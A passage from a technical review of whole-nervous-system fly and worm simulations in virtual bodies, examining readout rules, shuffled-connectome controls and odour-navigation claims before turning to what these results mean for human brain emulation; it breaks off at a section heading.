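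Outsiders could not check the new part of the work either, because Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. When The Verge relayed the criticism, Andregg stood by the claim, conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica and argued that there are different levels of uploading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, another critique, replies that by that standard any model built on anatomical wiring would count as a partial upload, including the models Eon started from.

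Both critiques also argue that the video may not need the brain model. The controllers already contain the movements, so a short script that triggered grooming when there was dust, feeding when there was sugar and walking otherwise might produce much the same result. The argument is plausible, but neither critique reports testing such a script.

### From firing rates to a turn

Eon's post gives no formula for its readout. Muñoz Arias does give one, for a walking fly with the same type of body. Its handles are DNg100 for forward walking, DNa02 for turning and MDN for walking backwards. The readout averages each firing rate $r$ over 100 ms. The forward command $D$ is the one given earlier, DNg100's rate divided by 150 Hz, with a maximum of 1. The turning command $a$ is

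$$a = \frac{r_{\text{DNa02, left}} - r_{\text{DNa02, right}}}{50\ \text{Hz}}$$

The two commands then set the drive $u$ to the legs on each side, where clip replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1:

$$u_{\text{left}} = D\,\big[1 - 0.8\,\text{clip}(a, 0, 1)\big], \qquad u_{\text{right}} = D\,\big[1 - 0.8\,\text{clip}(-a, 0, 1)\big]$$

Suppose DNg100 fires at 120 Hz, the left DNa02 at 40 Hz and the right DNa02 at 15 Hz. The forward command is 120/150 = 0.8, and the turning command is (40 − 15)/50 = 0.5. The left legs therefore receive 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.48. For the right legs, clip(−0.5, 0, 1) is zero, so they receive the full 0.8. Because the left legs receive a weaker command, the simulated fly turns left, as a real fly does when its left DNa02 is more active.

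Other firing rates give these results:

| DNg100 (Hz) | Left DNa02 (Hz) | Right DNa02 (Hz) | Left drive | Right drive | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.80 | left turn |
| 60 | 40 | 15 | 0.24 | 0.40 | left turn, slower |
| 120 | 80 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.80 | sharpest left turn at this speed |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | straight ahead, full drive |

If MDN fires above 20 Hz and faster than DNg100, both sides instead receive a drive of $-r_{\text{MDN}}/(150\text{ Hz})$, with a minimum of −1. At 90 Hz the drive is −0.6, and the fly walks backwards.

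The firing rates come from the connectome, but the builder of the simulation chooses the constants that convert them into movement. If the turning rule divided by 100 Hz instead of 50 Hz, the spikes in the first row would give the left legs a drive of 0.64, and the turn would be gentler. How sharply such a fly turns therefore depends partly on the builder's choice of constant.

The averaging also makes steering jumpy. Each side has a single DNa02 neuron, and one extra spike within 100 ms raises its average rate by 10 Hz. When the fly is walking straight, one extra spike on the left lowers the drive to the left legs by 16%, and five produce the sharpest possible turn. Even a slight imbalance between the two sides therefore produces a turn, which would help explain why the BANC fly drifted when the walking command also activated DNa02.

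Escape needs a yes-or-no decision instead of a graded command, so Muñoz Arias added a detector. It signals take-off when the giant fibre on one side fires twice within 10 ms, or when the combined rate of two other escape neurons on one side, DNp02 and DNp11, reaches 40 Hz. An earlier version needed only one giant fibre spike, but it produced false alarms in the first control runs. With the two-spike rule, an approaching disc triggered the signal in all 16 MaleCNS runs under each of 12 conditions, and a receding disc never did. The wiring made the escape neurons fire, but the response looked selective partly because of the chosen threshold.

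### Reading the leg motor neurons

Minnick and colleagues moved the readout closer to the muscles, to the leg motor neurons, but they reduced the activity of those neurons to six totals, one for each leg. A higher total makes that leg take larger steps.

This rule can reverse a turn. In the silent network, driving the left DNa02 excites the left legs, which then take larger steps and push the fly to the right instead of the left. The fly could turn left only if DNa02 lowered the activity of the left legs, as it did in the earlier tests with background activity.

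The totals also lose the direction of each movement. A leg has motor neurons that swing it forward and others that swing it back, and a total counts both alike. When Minnick and colleagues drove MDN, about eight leg motor neurons fired. The gait rule can only turn their firing into forward steps, so the simulation cannot show whether MDN would make the fly back up.

Muñoz Arias kept the motor neurons separate and let each one pull on its own joint in its own direction. This worked well for feeding, which involves only a few joints and no balance. However, the haustellum, the outer part of the proboscis, extended only in MaleCNS.

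The legs worked much less well and could not hold the fly up. Its body stayed 0.75 to 0.86 mm above the ground, the same height as when it was limp. When Muñoz Arias replayed a standing posture in the same body, the height was 1.1 to 1.5 mm.

The resistance reflex was probably too weak to keep the fly standing. With the simplest actuator, it reduced an imposed movement by only 27% in MaleCNS and 12% in BANC, whereas a standing fly must continuously resist nearly all of the bending that its weight would cause at several joints in each leg. Its motor neurons also need steady input, which in a network that is silent at rest can come only from the leg sensors or a command added by the experimenter.

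Walking failed too. With all six legs on the ground, an average of only 1.5 legs stepped at a time, and the fly tipped over. The front legs alternated at 8.5 to 9.5 Hz, compared with about 11 Hz in real flies, but the six legs never stepped in a coordinated pattern. Muñoz Arias cites another simulation of MaleCNS in a body, Aldunate Rodríguez's *Embodied whole-CNS emulation of Drosophila melanogaster* (2026), which also sorts behaviours into those that emerge from the connectome and those that do not.

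### Staying in the air

Flight needs two readouts because a fly has two kinds of flight muscle. Power muscles beat the wings, and small steering muscles adjust each stroke. In Muñoz Arias's simulation, spikes to the power muscles keep the wings beating, as described earlier. For steering, the activity $m$ of each muscle depends on how far its motor neuron's rate has risen or fallen from rest:

$$m = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{\Delta r}{60\ \text{Hz}}$$

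A rise of 30 Hz, for example, increases the activity from 0.5 to 0.75. The simulation limits $m$ to between −0.5 and 1.5 and smooths it over 50 ms. An artificial neural network from another research group then converts the activity of 12 steering muscles, one of which Muñoz Arias held constant, into wing angles. The flight simulation therefore relies on a trained component even though it starts from motor neuron spikes.

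The steering signals were only partly realistic. Muñoz Arias activated 11 muscles one at a time and compared the effects with published ones. The change in how far the wing swings was in the right direction for 8 of the 11 muscles, and the change in how far it leaves its usual plane was in the right direction for 7. Guessing would get five or six right on average. Results were clearer for the descending neuron DNa04. In both connectomes, stimulating it sent activity through the nerve cord to the steering muscles and turned the fly towards the stimulated side.

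In free flight, the fly tipped over within 28 to 245 ms, or about 6 to 53 wingbeats, and its halteres did not correct the fall. The readout may be part of the problem, since it smooths over 50 ms, which spreads a correction across about 11 wingbeats, and the quickest falls took only about six. A hand-made controller that adjusted the wing angles kept the fly upright for 0.54 s at most.

The fly stayed in the air only when flybody's trained flight network controlled the wings. This network follows a given path, and Muñoz Arias used firing rates from the connectome simulation to update the path ahead every 10 ms. The difference in firing rate between the left and right DNa04 neurons set the turning rate, and the average firing rate of the power motor neurons set the rate of climb. Stimulating DNa04 on one side turned the fly towards that side at about 400 degrees a second in both connectomes.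 Doubling the drive to DNg02 made the BANC fly climb 3 cm.

Muñoz Arias concludes that the connectome contains the command layer of flight. The DNa04 turns only weakly support this because the experimenter stimulated the same neuron that the readout measures. The formula converts each hertz of difference between the two sides into a commanded turn of 0.05 radians a second, so driving one side at 200 Hz produces a command of about 570 degrees a second regardless of the rest of the wiring. The earlier DNa04 test is better evidence because the signal had to cross the nerve cord and reach the right muscles. The climb also depended on the wiring, since activity had to spread from DNg02 to the power motor neurons.

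None of the connectome's descending neurons used for flight responded when something disturbed the fly's body, and a rotating visual pattern did not steer the fly during flight. The trained network alone kept the fly stable.

### Possible reasons for the failures

Muñoz Arias offers three explanations for the missing coordination. Synapse counts may be a poor guide to synaptic strength, which varies within and between animals. The model lacks neuromodulators, plasticity and nearly all electrical synapses. The simulated body may also respond to forces differently from a real one. All three could be true. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that simulations let researchers alter the neural controller and the body freely, so in principle they can test each explanation separately.

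#### The body's mechanics

The missing behaviour is possible in both bodies. NeuroMechFly can stand in a replayed posture and walk with replayed steps, and flybody can fly with its trained network. But that network learned to fly in the simulated body and could adapt to its errors, whereas a connectome comes from an animal with a real body and has no chance to adapt to the simulated one.

The body's excess damping cannot fully explain the failure in flight, because the simulated fly still tipped over after Muñoz Arias cancelled the damping. A similar test for standing would keep the network fixed and vary the passive stiffness of the leg joints within limits measured in real flies. If the simulated fly stood up at a realistic stiffness, the earlier failure to stand would have come from the body's mechanics.

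#### Synaptic strength

A model can reproduce some muscle coordination without exact connection strengths. In the nerve-cord model by Guan and colleagues, opposing muscle groups at the same joint tended to alternate, although each connection's strength was proportional to its synapse count. The alternation disappeared when the researchers moved inputs from one muscle group to the opposing one, even though this changed the total excitation and inhibition that a typical motor neuron received by only 2 to 4%. When they moved inputs within the same group, most of the alternation remained, at 89% of the original score in MaleCNS.

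Alternation at a joint therefore depends more on which muscle group an input reaches than on the input's exact strength. However, only 9 of the 20 pairs of muscle groups in MaleCNS contributed to the score, and the experiment did not test coordination between legs. Many joints in a body driven by this model would still not move properly.

To test whether wrong connection strengths prevent walking, researchers could run the embodied fly simulation many times with strengths drawn at random around the synapse counts. If the six legs coordinated in a fair share of the runs, using the counts as strengths would probably be the problem. If the legs never coordinated, researchers could look next at what the model leaves out. Training the strengths until the fly walked would be less informative, because training can make a network do things it never did in the animal.

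#### Missing signals

Electrical synapses clearly matter for escape. After Muñoz Arias added them by hand, the jump motor neuron fired 0.2 ms after every giant fibre spike, close to the 0.3 ms measured in flies. But adding them did not fix the whole escape circuit. The flight muscle motor neurons responded to at most half of the giant fibre spikes in MaleCNS, 4 to 5 ms late, and to none in BANC.

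A builder can make this kind of repair only where biologists already know that an electrical synapse exists. For walking, experiments on live flies could show whether looking for more of these synapses is worthwhile. If flies still coordinated their legs after researchers disabled electrical synapses in the leg circuits, those synapses would not be what the simulation lacks. Researchers could test neuromodulators similarly, by blocking them one at a time.

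Headless flies can walk when light activates DNg100, so walking does not require moment-to-moment coordination from the brain. Whatever the simulation lacks is probably in the nerve cord, the legs or the connections between them.

#### The neuron model

The use of spiking neurons may be another cause, since Muñoz Arias's leg circuits almost never produced a rhythm with them. Modeling the cord's non-spiking neurons with smooth rates and the rest with spikes would test this without a new map. That change would probably not be enough to produce walking, because the six legs did not coordinate in the smooth-rate model either.

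## Testing whether the wiring or the added controller produces the behaviour

When a simulated fly walks to its food, the behaviour may come from the connectome or from the controller that links the connectome to the legs. To find out which, researchers change one part at a time and check whether the behaviour persists. They replace the connectome with a shuffled copy, disconnect the senses or switch off the controller.

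### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In the most extreme replacement so far, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body, and the fly walked realistically (*The digital sphinx*).

The fly's body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. A random table mixes these readings and passes them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or position. A decoder then compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and turns them into torques for 42 leg actuators. The researchers trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, until the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies.

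Pairing a worm's nervous system with a fly's body is deliberately absurd, since worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can produce lifelike movement even when the biology built into a model is wrong. They also conclude that an unrealistic connection between brain and body makes the whole model meaningless, even if the brain and body are each accurate.

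*The digital sphinx* proposes that the worm's wiring served only as a source of varied activity for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would have done as well, but it does not test this. In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asked for that test and suggested also trying a shuffled connectome or some simpler system. Without these controls, the experiment shows that the wrong connectome can be enough to produce the behaviour, but not that any network would be.

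A second reviewer pointed out that worms crawl in rhythmic waves, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. Brunton and colleagues suggest instead that the rhythm came from cyclic signals that the stepping legs sent into the network. Feeding the 148 sensor readings straight to the decoder would show whether the decoder needed the worm neurons.

A third reviewer doubted that the model is "scientifically meaningless", because many animals' rhythm circuits may work in similar ways, and expected a worm connectome to do worse at tasks such as visual navigation. The reviewer also asked how anyone would have recognised a useless model if it had used a fly's brain with correctly wired senses. Most simulated flies fit that description, and the paper does not answer the question.

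The warning applies most directly to simulations with trained parts. Mineault found that several of the demonstrations that spread online after the release of MaleCNS added a trained, flexible controller to the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself. In one, a simulated fly plays the video game Beat Saber. The fly makes little use of what it sees, and its creator said it had learned a single track too closely to play others.

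### A fly connectome trained to walk

One project with trained parts did compare its connectome with other networks. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller called FlyGM from the FlyWire brain connectome and trained it to walk, turn and fly in flybody.

The signed synapse counts in FlyGM stay fixed and determine how neurons influence each other. Training sets nearly everything else, including a few numbers that describe each neuron, the rule that updates the neurons, and the decoder that turns their output into 59 commands to the body. A trained encoder compresses the body's readings into 32 numbers and sends all 32 to every sensory neuron, whatever sense that neuron serves. FlyGM first learned to copy flybody's existing controller, then improved through reinforcement learning.

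The comparison networks went through the same training. This table shows the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees:

| Network | Straight walk at 2 cm/s | Sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome with signed synapse counts | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Connectome, every connection equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Connectome, every connection equal, no per-neuron numbers | 5.00 | 13.23 |
| Rewired, same number of connections per neuron | 7.84 | 13.55 |
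| Standard artificial network | 6.76 | 13.90 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 125.36 |

The real wiring did best, but the comparison was slightly uneven because every connection in the rewired and random networks had the same strength and sign. It is fairer to compare the rewired network with a version of the connectome whose connections are also equal. This reduces the real wiring's lead on the sharp turn from 5.3 degrees to 2.6, but hardly changes it on the straight walk. Jin and colleagues did not report results for a rewired network with signed synapse counts.

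These results suggest that a fly's wiring is a good starting structure for a learning system. They are weak evidence about how flies walk, because FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord and the trained decoder has to take its place. The rewired network also learned to walk and turn, so only the difference in error is evidence that the wiring helps.

### Shuffling the connectome by degrees

What a null network can show depends on what its shuffle preserves. Muñoz Arias used five kinds:

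| Null network | What the shuffle moves | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | targets of connections, across the whole nervous system | each connection's source and synapse count |
| R1 | targets within a broad class on one side of the body | the class that receives each connection |
| R2 | targets within a cell type | the cell type that receives each connection |
| R2seg | targets within a cell type and leg segment | the cell type and the leg |
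| W | synapse counts among a neuron's own connections | exactly who connects to whom |

A behaviour that disappears under R0 may need only a rough route from the right senses to the right muscles, but one that disappears under R2 depends on which individual neurons connect. R2 is less strict in BANC than in MaleCNS because a quarter of BANC's neurons have no type label, and Muñoz Arias had to shuffle those within their broad class.

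The sugar signal that drives feeding depends on the right types of neuron being joined by the right number of synapses, but neurons of the same type are interchangeable. The proboscis motor neuron MN9 was silent under R0 and R1, and nearly silent under W, but it kept firing in every shuffled R2 network. In MaleCNS it fired at 51 to 54 Hz in the R2 networks, compared with 51 Hz with the real wiring. In BANC it fired faster in the R2 networks, at 24 to 45 Hz compared with 20 Hz.

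The leg reflex depended on finer detail. In MaleCNS, the joint moved 0.29 to 0.51 times as far with the motors on as with them off, depending on the actuator. In ten R2 and W copies, it moved 0.60 to 1.01 times as far. BANC's reflex also fell outside the range of 20 copies with both energy-tracking actuators that Muñoz Arias tested, but it fell inside the range in an earlier test with the simplest actuator.

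The rhythm in the leg circuits depended on cell types, synapse counts and which leg each connection was in. With the real wiring, an average of 4.75 of the six leg circuits oscillated. Under the R2 shuffle, the number fell to between 0 and 2.75, partly because the shuffle moved connections from one leg to another. When the shuffle kept connections within their leg, 1.25 to 5.25 circuits oscillated. Almost none oscillated under W.

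The MaleCNS fly's take-off signal appeared in every run of all five R2 and all five W copies, so it does not need exact partners or exact synapse counts. Some W copies signalled take-off even with no threat present. Muñoz Arias, however, also lists the signal among the results that need the real wiring.

#### Why five copies are too few

Muñoz Arias counts a result as dependent on the wiring if the real network falls outside the range of all its shuffled copies. Suppose the real wiring were in fact no different from a shuffle. With five copies there would be six networks, and the real one would be equally likely to hold any rank from first to sixth. It would come first or last in two cases out of six. For $n$ copies, the chance of such a false result is

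$$P = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

If the real wiring were no different from its shuffled copies, it would still score highest or lowest by chance 33% of the time with five copies, 18% with ten and about 10% with 20. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 39 copies. Muñoz Arias therefore treats a single result with five copies as only an indication and looks for agreement across shuffles, measurements and connectomes. Agreement is weaker evidence when the tests overlap, as in the MaleCNS reflex test, where all four actuators were tested with the same push on the same joint.

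### When a shuffled copy is a poor comparison

A shuffle can change more than the researcher intends. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foragers whose brains started from a compressed FlyWire connectome or from shuffled versions of it. In the connectome, 0.012% of the output of the smell receptors goes directly to descending neurons. Two standard shuffles raised this to more than 10%, which gave the foragers a direct route from smell to movement.

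After 600 generations, foragers with shuffled brains outperformed those with the real wiring. The difference nearly vanished when Park used shuffles that kept every connection out of the sensory neurons and into the descending neurons. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome raised its final score in all ten repeats. The gap had appeared only late in evolution, and Park's main measure, the average score over the whole run, did not differ detectably between the real wiring and any of the shuffles. Even so, a standard shuffle can alter the boundary between senses and muscles as much as it alters the circuits in between.

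Settings tuned on the real wiring cause the opposite problem. Researchers often adjust values that the connectome lacks, such as synaptic strength, until the real network works, and then reuse them in the shuffled copies. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculated how large an advantage this creates when the wiring has no effect at all. If scores vary across settings with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the real and shuffled networks' scores have correlation $\rho$, the expected false advantage is

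$$\text{bias} = \sigma\,(1-\rho)\,\lambda$$

The factor $\lambda$ grows as the researcher keeps a smaller share of the settings, choosing those in which the real network scores best. It is 0.80 if they keep the best half and 1.75 if they keep the best tenth. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the real wiring would seem to score 0.08 higher in the first case and 0.18 higher in the second.

The remedy is to tune each network separately, within limits that experiments support. Liu tried this on models of three fly circuits. Some conclusions held throughout, including that keeping reward and punishment signals separate improves learning, but others reversed. The network with the real wiring from the Kenyon cells to the memory centre's output neurons scored 0.09 higher in accuracy than a shuffled version when each had its own best settings, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent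 with brain imaging. With the mix of active cells inferred from imaging, the real-wiring model could not learn at all. Since real flies do learn, this points to a fault in the model.

Starting weights can carry the same bias. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in models of the fly's motion vision, the connectome's apparent advantage changed substantially when the comparison used neither previously trained starting weights nor a weak random null.

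Training can also hide a difference in mechanism, because networks that work differently can reach the same score. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained models of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Models with 70% of their connections moved could hold a heading over 40 steps as well as models with the real wiring. But the trained models with real wiring that they examined represented heading as a ring of activity, while none of 12 shuffled models did.

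### A fly that finds odours

The clearest dispute over whether the wiring or the added controller produces the behaviour concerns the simulated fly built by Minnick and colleagues, which reached 95% of its odour sources. They trained no part of it, so the warning about trained decoders doesn't apply to it.

Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, explored nine arenas that held 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. Each fly had 20 seconds per arena. Flies with the real BANC wiring reached an average of 30.25 sources, compared with 5.80 for flies with a shuffled copy equivalent to R0 and 3.45 for flies with the memory centre removed. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.20. The worst intact fly reached 27 sources, and the best shuffled fly reached 11. Minnick and colleagues concluded that navigation came from the measured wiring.

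#### Replaying the movements without the senses

They also ran a replay control, which plays back the motor commands from a successful run and ignores what the fly senses. If the replayed fly does as well as the original, the original didn't need sensory input to succeed.

Replaying the commands from a successful run at the same starting position would repeat its path, so Minnick and colleagues first rotated the fly by 30 degrees. The replays reached 2% of an arena's sources on average, and 169 of 180 reached none. Flies that could use their senses reached 94% from the same rotated start.

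The 94% result is more informative than the replay's failure, because the replay was almost bound to fail. After a 30-degree rotation, a path that led to a source 25 mm away ends about 13 mm from it, and a fly has to come within 2.5 mm. The flies with working senses corrected for the rotation, which shows that sensory feedback steered them, but not whether the feedback acted through the connectome or through something added to it.

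A replay can show that a success did not depend on the senses. Muñoz Arias put the walking fly described earlier, which steers only through descending neurons, into the same kind of arena. The BANC version reached 5.0 food sources, more than its shuffled copy or a random walk. But its replay reached 4.4, a difference well within chance, because the fly's path happened to be a good shape for running into food.

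#### The rule that does the steering

In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, a hand-written rule compares the odour on the two sides of the head and shortens the steps on the side where it is stronger, which turns the fly towards the source. The connectome supplies a number called the valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns and whether it turns towards the odour or away:

$$v = \frac{\text{approach spikes} - \text{avoidance spikes}}{37.35}$$

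The spikes come from the memory centre's output neurons, 75 of which promote approach and 25 avoidance. The rule then multiplies the step size on the side with more odour by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v, \qquad |e| = \tanh(\beta^2), \qquad \beta = 500\,\frac{L-R}{\text{mean of } L \text{ and } R}$$

with a minimum of 0.3. $L$ and $R$ are the odour strengths on the left and right. If they differ by only 1%, $\beta$ is 5 and $|e|$ is practically 1, so the fly turns at full strength. The connectome in Muñoz Arias's simulation could not steer by so small a difference, but the hand-written rule reads it directly from the arena, without noise.

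For a difference of 1% or more, the valence has these effects:

| Condition | Valence | Step size, side with more odour | Step size, other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 1.41 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Valence held at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled wiring | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Memory centre removed | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real wiring after learning to avoid the odour | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

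The shuffled fly fails because its steps hardly differ between the two sides. The intact fly's valence was also close to constant. The total output of its memory centre, averaged over a run, stayed within 1% across all 180 runs. In effect, the network supplied a signal to approach, and the rule determined which way the fly went.

Minnick and colleagues' experiments already suggested this. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a memory centre reached none. When the researchers held the valence at 1.44, the same flies reached all three every time, and shuffled flies reached an average of 2.55. Intact flies with the valence held at zero reached none. In their discussion, the researchers accept that these tests concern only the valence and do not show that the connectome computes the turn. In the abstract, they state more simply that navigation needs the measured wiring.

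#### The rebuild

Muñoz Arias rebuilt this simulation from its published description and tested the rule directly. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32, with BANC:

| Test | Real wiring | Shuffled | Memory centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.25 | 5.80 | 3.45 |
| Rebuild as described | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuild, odour rule off | 1.9 | | |
| Rebuild, valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

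With the odour rule off, the intact fly reached 1.9, the same as a random walk, even though its network still produced the full valence. With the valence fixed at 1, all three networks navigated about equally well, and the fly with no memory centre did slightly better than the intact one.

The rebuild reached 71% of the sources, compared with 95% in the original, so it missed the margin of 15 percentage points that Muñoz Arias had set beforehand. The absolute scores are hard to compare because the description left some choices open, including the layout of the arenas. However, holding the valence fixed had the same effect in the original simulation, so the main conclusion does not rest on the rebuild alone.

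Another problem is that Minnick and colleagues used the intact BANC network's divisor, 37.35, for the shuffled copies too. Liu describes this bias, in which shuffled copies keep a setting chosen for the real network. When Muñoz Arias instead gave each MaleCNS network its own divisor, based on its activity at rest, the shuffled network had a valence of 1.27 and reached 23.6 sources, more than the 19.7 that the real wiring reached. A divisor of its own would probably have restored the behaviour in the shuffled BANC fly as well, since its output neurons still favoured approach.

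The wiring does contribute something. An odour signal has to cross several layers of neurons to reach the output of the memory centre, and in BANC the shuffle cut that output from 154 spikes per step to 7.5. Another test by Minnick and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence because they switched off all the turning rules. When the smell neurons were active, driving the DNa01 steering neuron on either side turned the fly towards that side. In shuffled copies, the fly turned left whichever side they drove. Turning towards the driven side therefore depends on the wiring between one descending neuron and the legs, although the test covers a single command and not a search for food.

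#### Learning to avoid an odour

The same rule determines how the fly acts on the learning described earlier, in which punishment weakens synapses in the memory centre. Over six training episodes that paired an odour with punishment, firing fell from 103 to 37 spikes per step in the neurons that promote approach and stayed at about 50 in those that promote avoidance. The valence became negative, so the rule turned the fly away from the odour. Its closest approach to the source was typically 19.6 mm, compared with 0.15 mm without learning.

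This reversal depended on two choices made outside the network. When the researchers calculated the valence by adding up all the output neurons and let punishment weaken every synapse of this kind, it fell to 0.24 but could not go below zero, and 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the source. When they restored the subtraction but still let punishment act everywhere, approach and avoidance fell together and most flies walked past. The fly turned away only when they used the subtraction and confined punishment to the parts of the memory centre that handle unpleasant experiences. Experiments on live flies support both choices, so the learning is plausible. The simulation shows that weakening these synapses can shift the balance between two groups of neurons, but the hand-written rule again converts that balance into a turn.

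### A checklist for judging a demonstration

These questions apply to any simulation in which a connectome appears to control a body. A video alone answers almost none of them.

1. Which parts did people train or write by hand? If a trained decoder reads the connectome's output, assume that the decoder could produce the behaviour with other wiring until a control shows otherwise.
2. What passes from the connectome to the body? Thousands of motor neuron spikes leave the wiring much more to do than a speed and a turning rate.
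3. Does the behaviour survive if a constant replaces each of those signals? If so, the moment-to-moment control comes from somewhere else.
4. Can the added controller reach the goal without the connectome? If it has direct access to the position of the food or the direction of the odour, it probably can.
5. Which shuffles did the researchers use, and how many copies of each? A result that fails only when connections move across the whole nervous system may need no more than a rough route from sense to muscle.
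6. Did the shuffled copies get a fair chance? They need their own tuning and their own scaling factors, and the researchers should check whether the shuffle created or removed short cuts between senses and muscles.
7. Does the fly still succeed from a new starting position when a replay of its old commands fails? This tests whether it uses its senses, which is a separate matter from whether it uses its wiring.
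8. Does the result hold in a second connectome, and when the guessed settings change? One animal's map may have gaps or errors that produce the effect.
9. Does the simulation predict something that nobody built into it, such as what happens when an experimenter silences a particular neuron in a live animal?
10. Can other people run it? Muñoz Arias could find the role of the odour rule because Minnick and colleagues had published its formula.

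## What the worm and fly simulations suggest for human brain emulation

Nobody has mapped the connections of a whole human brain, so for now the choice of where to separate a simulated human brain from its body exists only in plans. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a detailed roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those results. They assume "brain-centeredness", the idea that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. They thought that work on emulation could test many of their assumptions. The worm and fly simulations are an early test of brain-centeredness, on much simpler animals and with models that fall well short of emulation.

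### What the human plans require of the body

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system with three parts. A brain emulator and a body simulator exchange nerve signals and some information about the state of the body, such as its glucose level. The body simulator also exchanges forces and sensations with an environment simulator. A robot could replace the virtual body.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" sets two standards for the simulated body. An "adequate" body gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, while a "convincing" one feels nearly or wholly like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body, which could lack some of the original senses. A human mind running for longer would need more, because people deprived of sensation or movement appear to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days.

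For each sense, the roadmap describes how a computer could produce the stimulus:

| Sense | Proposed method | Estimated demand |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | render the scene, in detail only where the eye is looking | at most 500 to 1,000 trillion calculations a second |
| Hearing | compute the vibration of the air | up to 16 trillion a second for a room 2 m across |
| Touch | detect collisions and compute forces on the skin | updates about a thousand times a second |
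| Body position | read muscle and tendon stretch from the body model | no figure given |
| Balance | compute fluid motion and gravity in the inner ear | very small |
| Pain | activate pain receptors when force or temperature is excessive | no figure given |

Simulating a complete set of muscles would take roughly another 100 trillion calculations a second. The total is a small fraction of what the brain would need, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the body "does not appear to pose a major bottleneck".

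That conclusion may be right about computing power, but the simulated flies failed to walk for a different reason. Their builders had trouble with the steps between physics and neurons, such as choosing how fast a joint sensor should fire and getting motor neurons to produce coordinated forces. The roadmap covers those steps in much less detail, though it includes a warning that standing and walking may need complex models because mechanics and nerve signals interact so closely. Muñoz Arias's fly, which could not hold itself up with its own motor neurons, supports this warning.

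Sandberg and Bostrom also mention replacing some of the guesswork with recordings of natural activity in the nerves and spinal cord. Researchers could check a body model against these recordings, and could also play the same recording into several versions of an emulation and compare the responses. Such data would help the fly projects, since many of their sensory firing rates are guesses.

Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) treated the body as a problem of encoding and decoding. The builder has to encode light, sound and body-wide signals such as hormones into neural activity, and decode neural activity into movement or language. The report leaves open whether an emulation should cover the whole body and nervous system or only the brain.

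The web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires a brain emulation to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, use at least simple point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. These minimum requirements include nothing about a body or sensory input, so a model with every optic nerve fibre held at zero could apparently qualify. The full report warns that meeting the minimum does not indicate how accurate a model is. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, also built the fly brain model that Eon Systems uses, and the summary discloses that he holds equity in the company.

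Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder. Andregg says the company intends to scan both brain and body so it can trace motor neurons to their muscles. In March 2026, Eon announced that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is, but the announcement doesn't set any requirements for the body.

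Other writers set a high standard without saying how to meet it. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on the path to human emulation, anticipates a digital brain in a virtual body that behaves indistinguishably from the real thing. A Gizmodo article written with Sandberg's help describes a virtual body that supplies all the critical functions of a real one, but notes that identifying those functions is not simple.

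### Three places to cut a human nervous system

Sandberg and Bostrom discuss leaving out the spinal cord, but neither roadmap compares the possible places to end the simulated nervous system, as builders of fly simulations have had to. The comparison here is inferred from human anatomy and the animal results.

In humans, 12 pairs of cranial nerves connect directly to the brain. They mainly serve the head, but one pair, the vagus nerves, also carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Another 31 pairs, the spinal nerves, connect the rest of the body to the spinal cord.

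| Cut | Signals the builder must supply | Signals the builder must interpret | Closest animal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the neck, keeping only the brain | sensory fibres of the cranial nerves, and the tracts that rise through the spinal cord | motor neurons of the head, tracts that descend to the cord, hormones | a fly brain alone can drive feeding, but walking needs an added controller |
| At the nerve roots, keeping the cord | sensory fibres of the cranial and spinal nerves | motor neurons of the head and body, nerves to the organs, hormones | a leg reflex works, but the fly cannot stand or walk |
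| None, with the whole body simulated | none directly, because simulated sense organs and other organs produce the signals | none directly, because simulated muscles and glands respond | simulated worms crawl, but have no working organs |

#### Cutting at the neck

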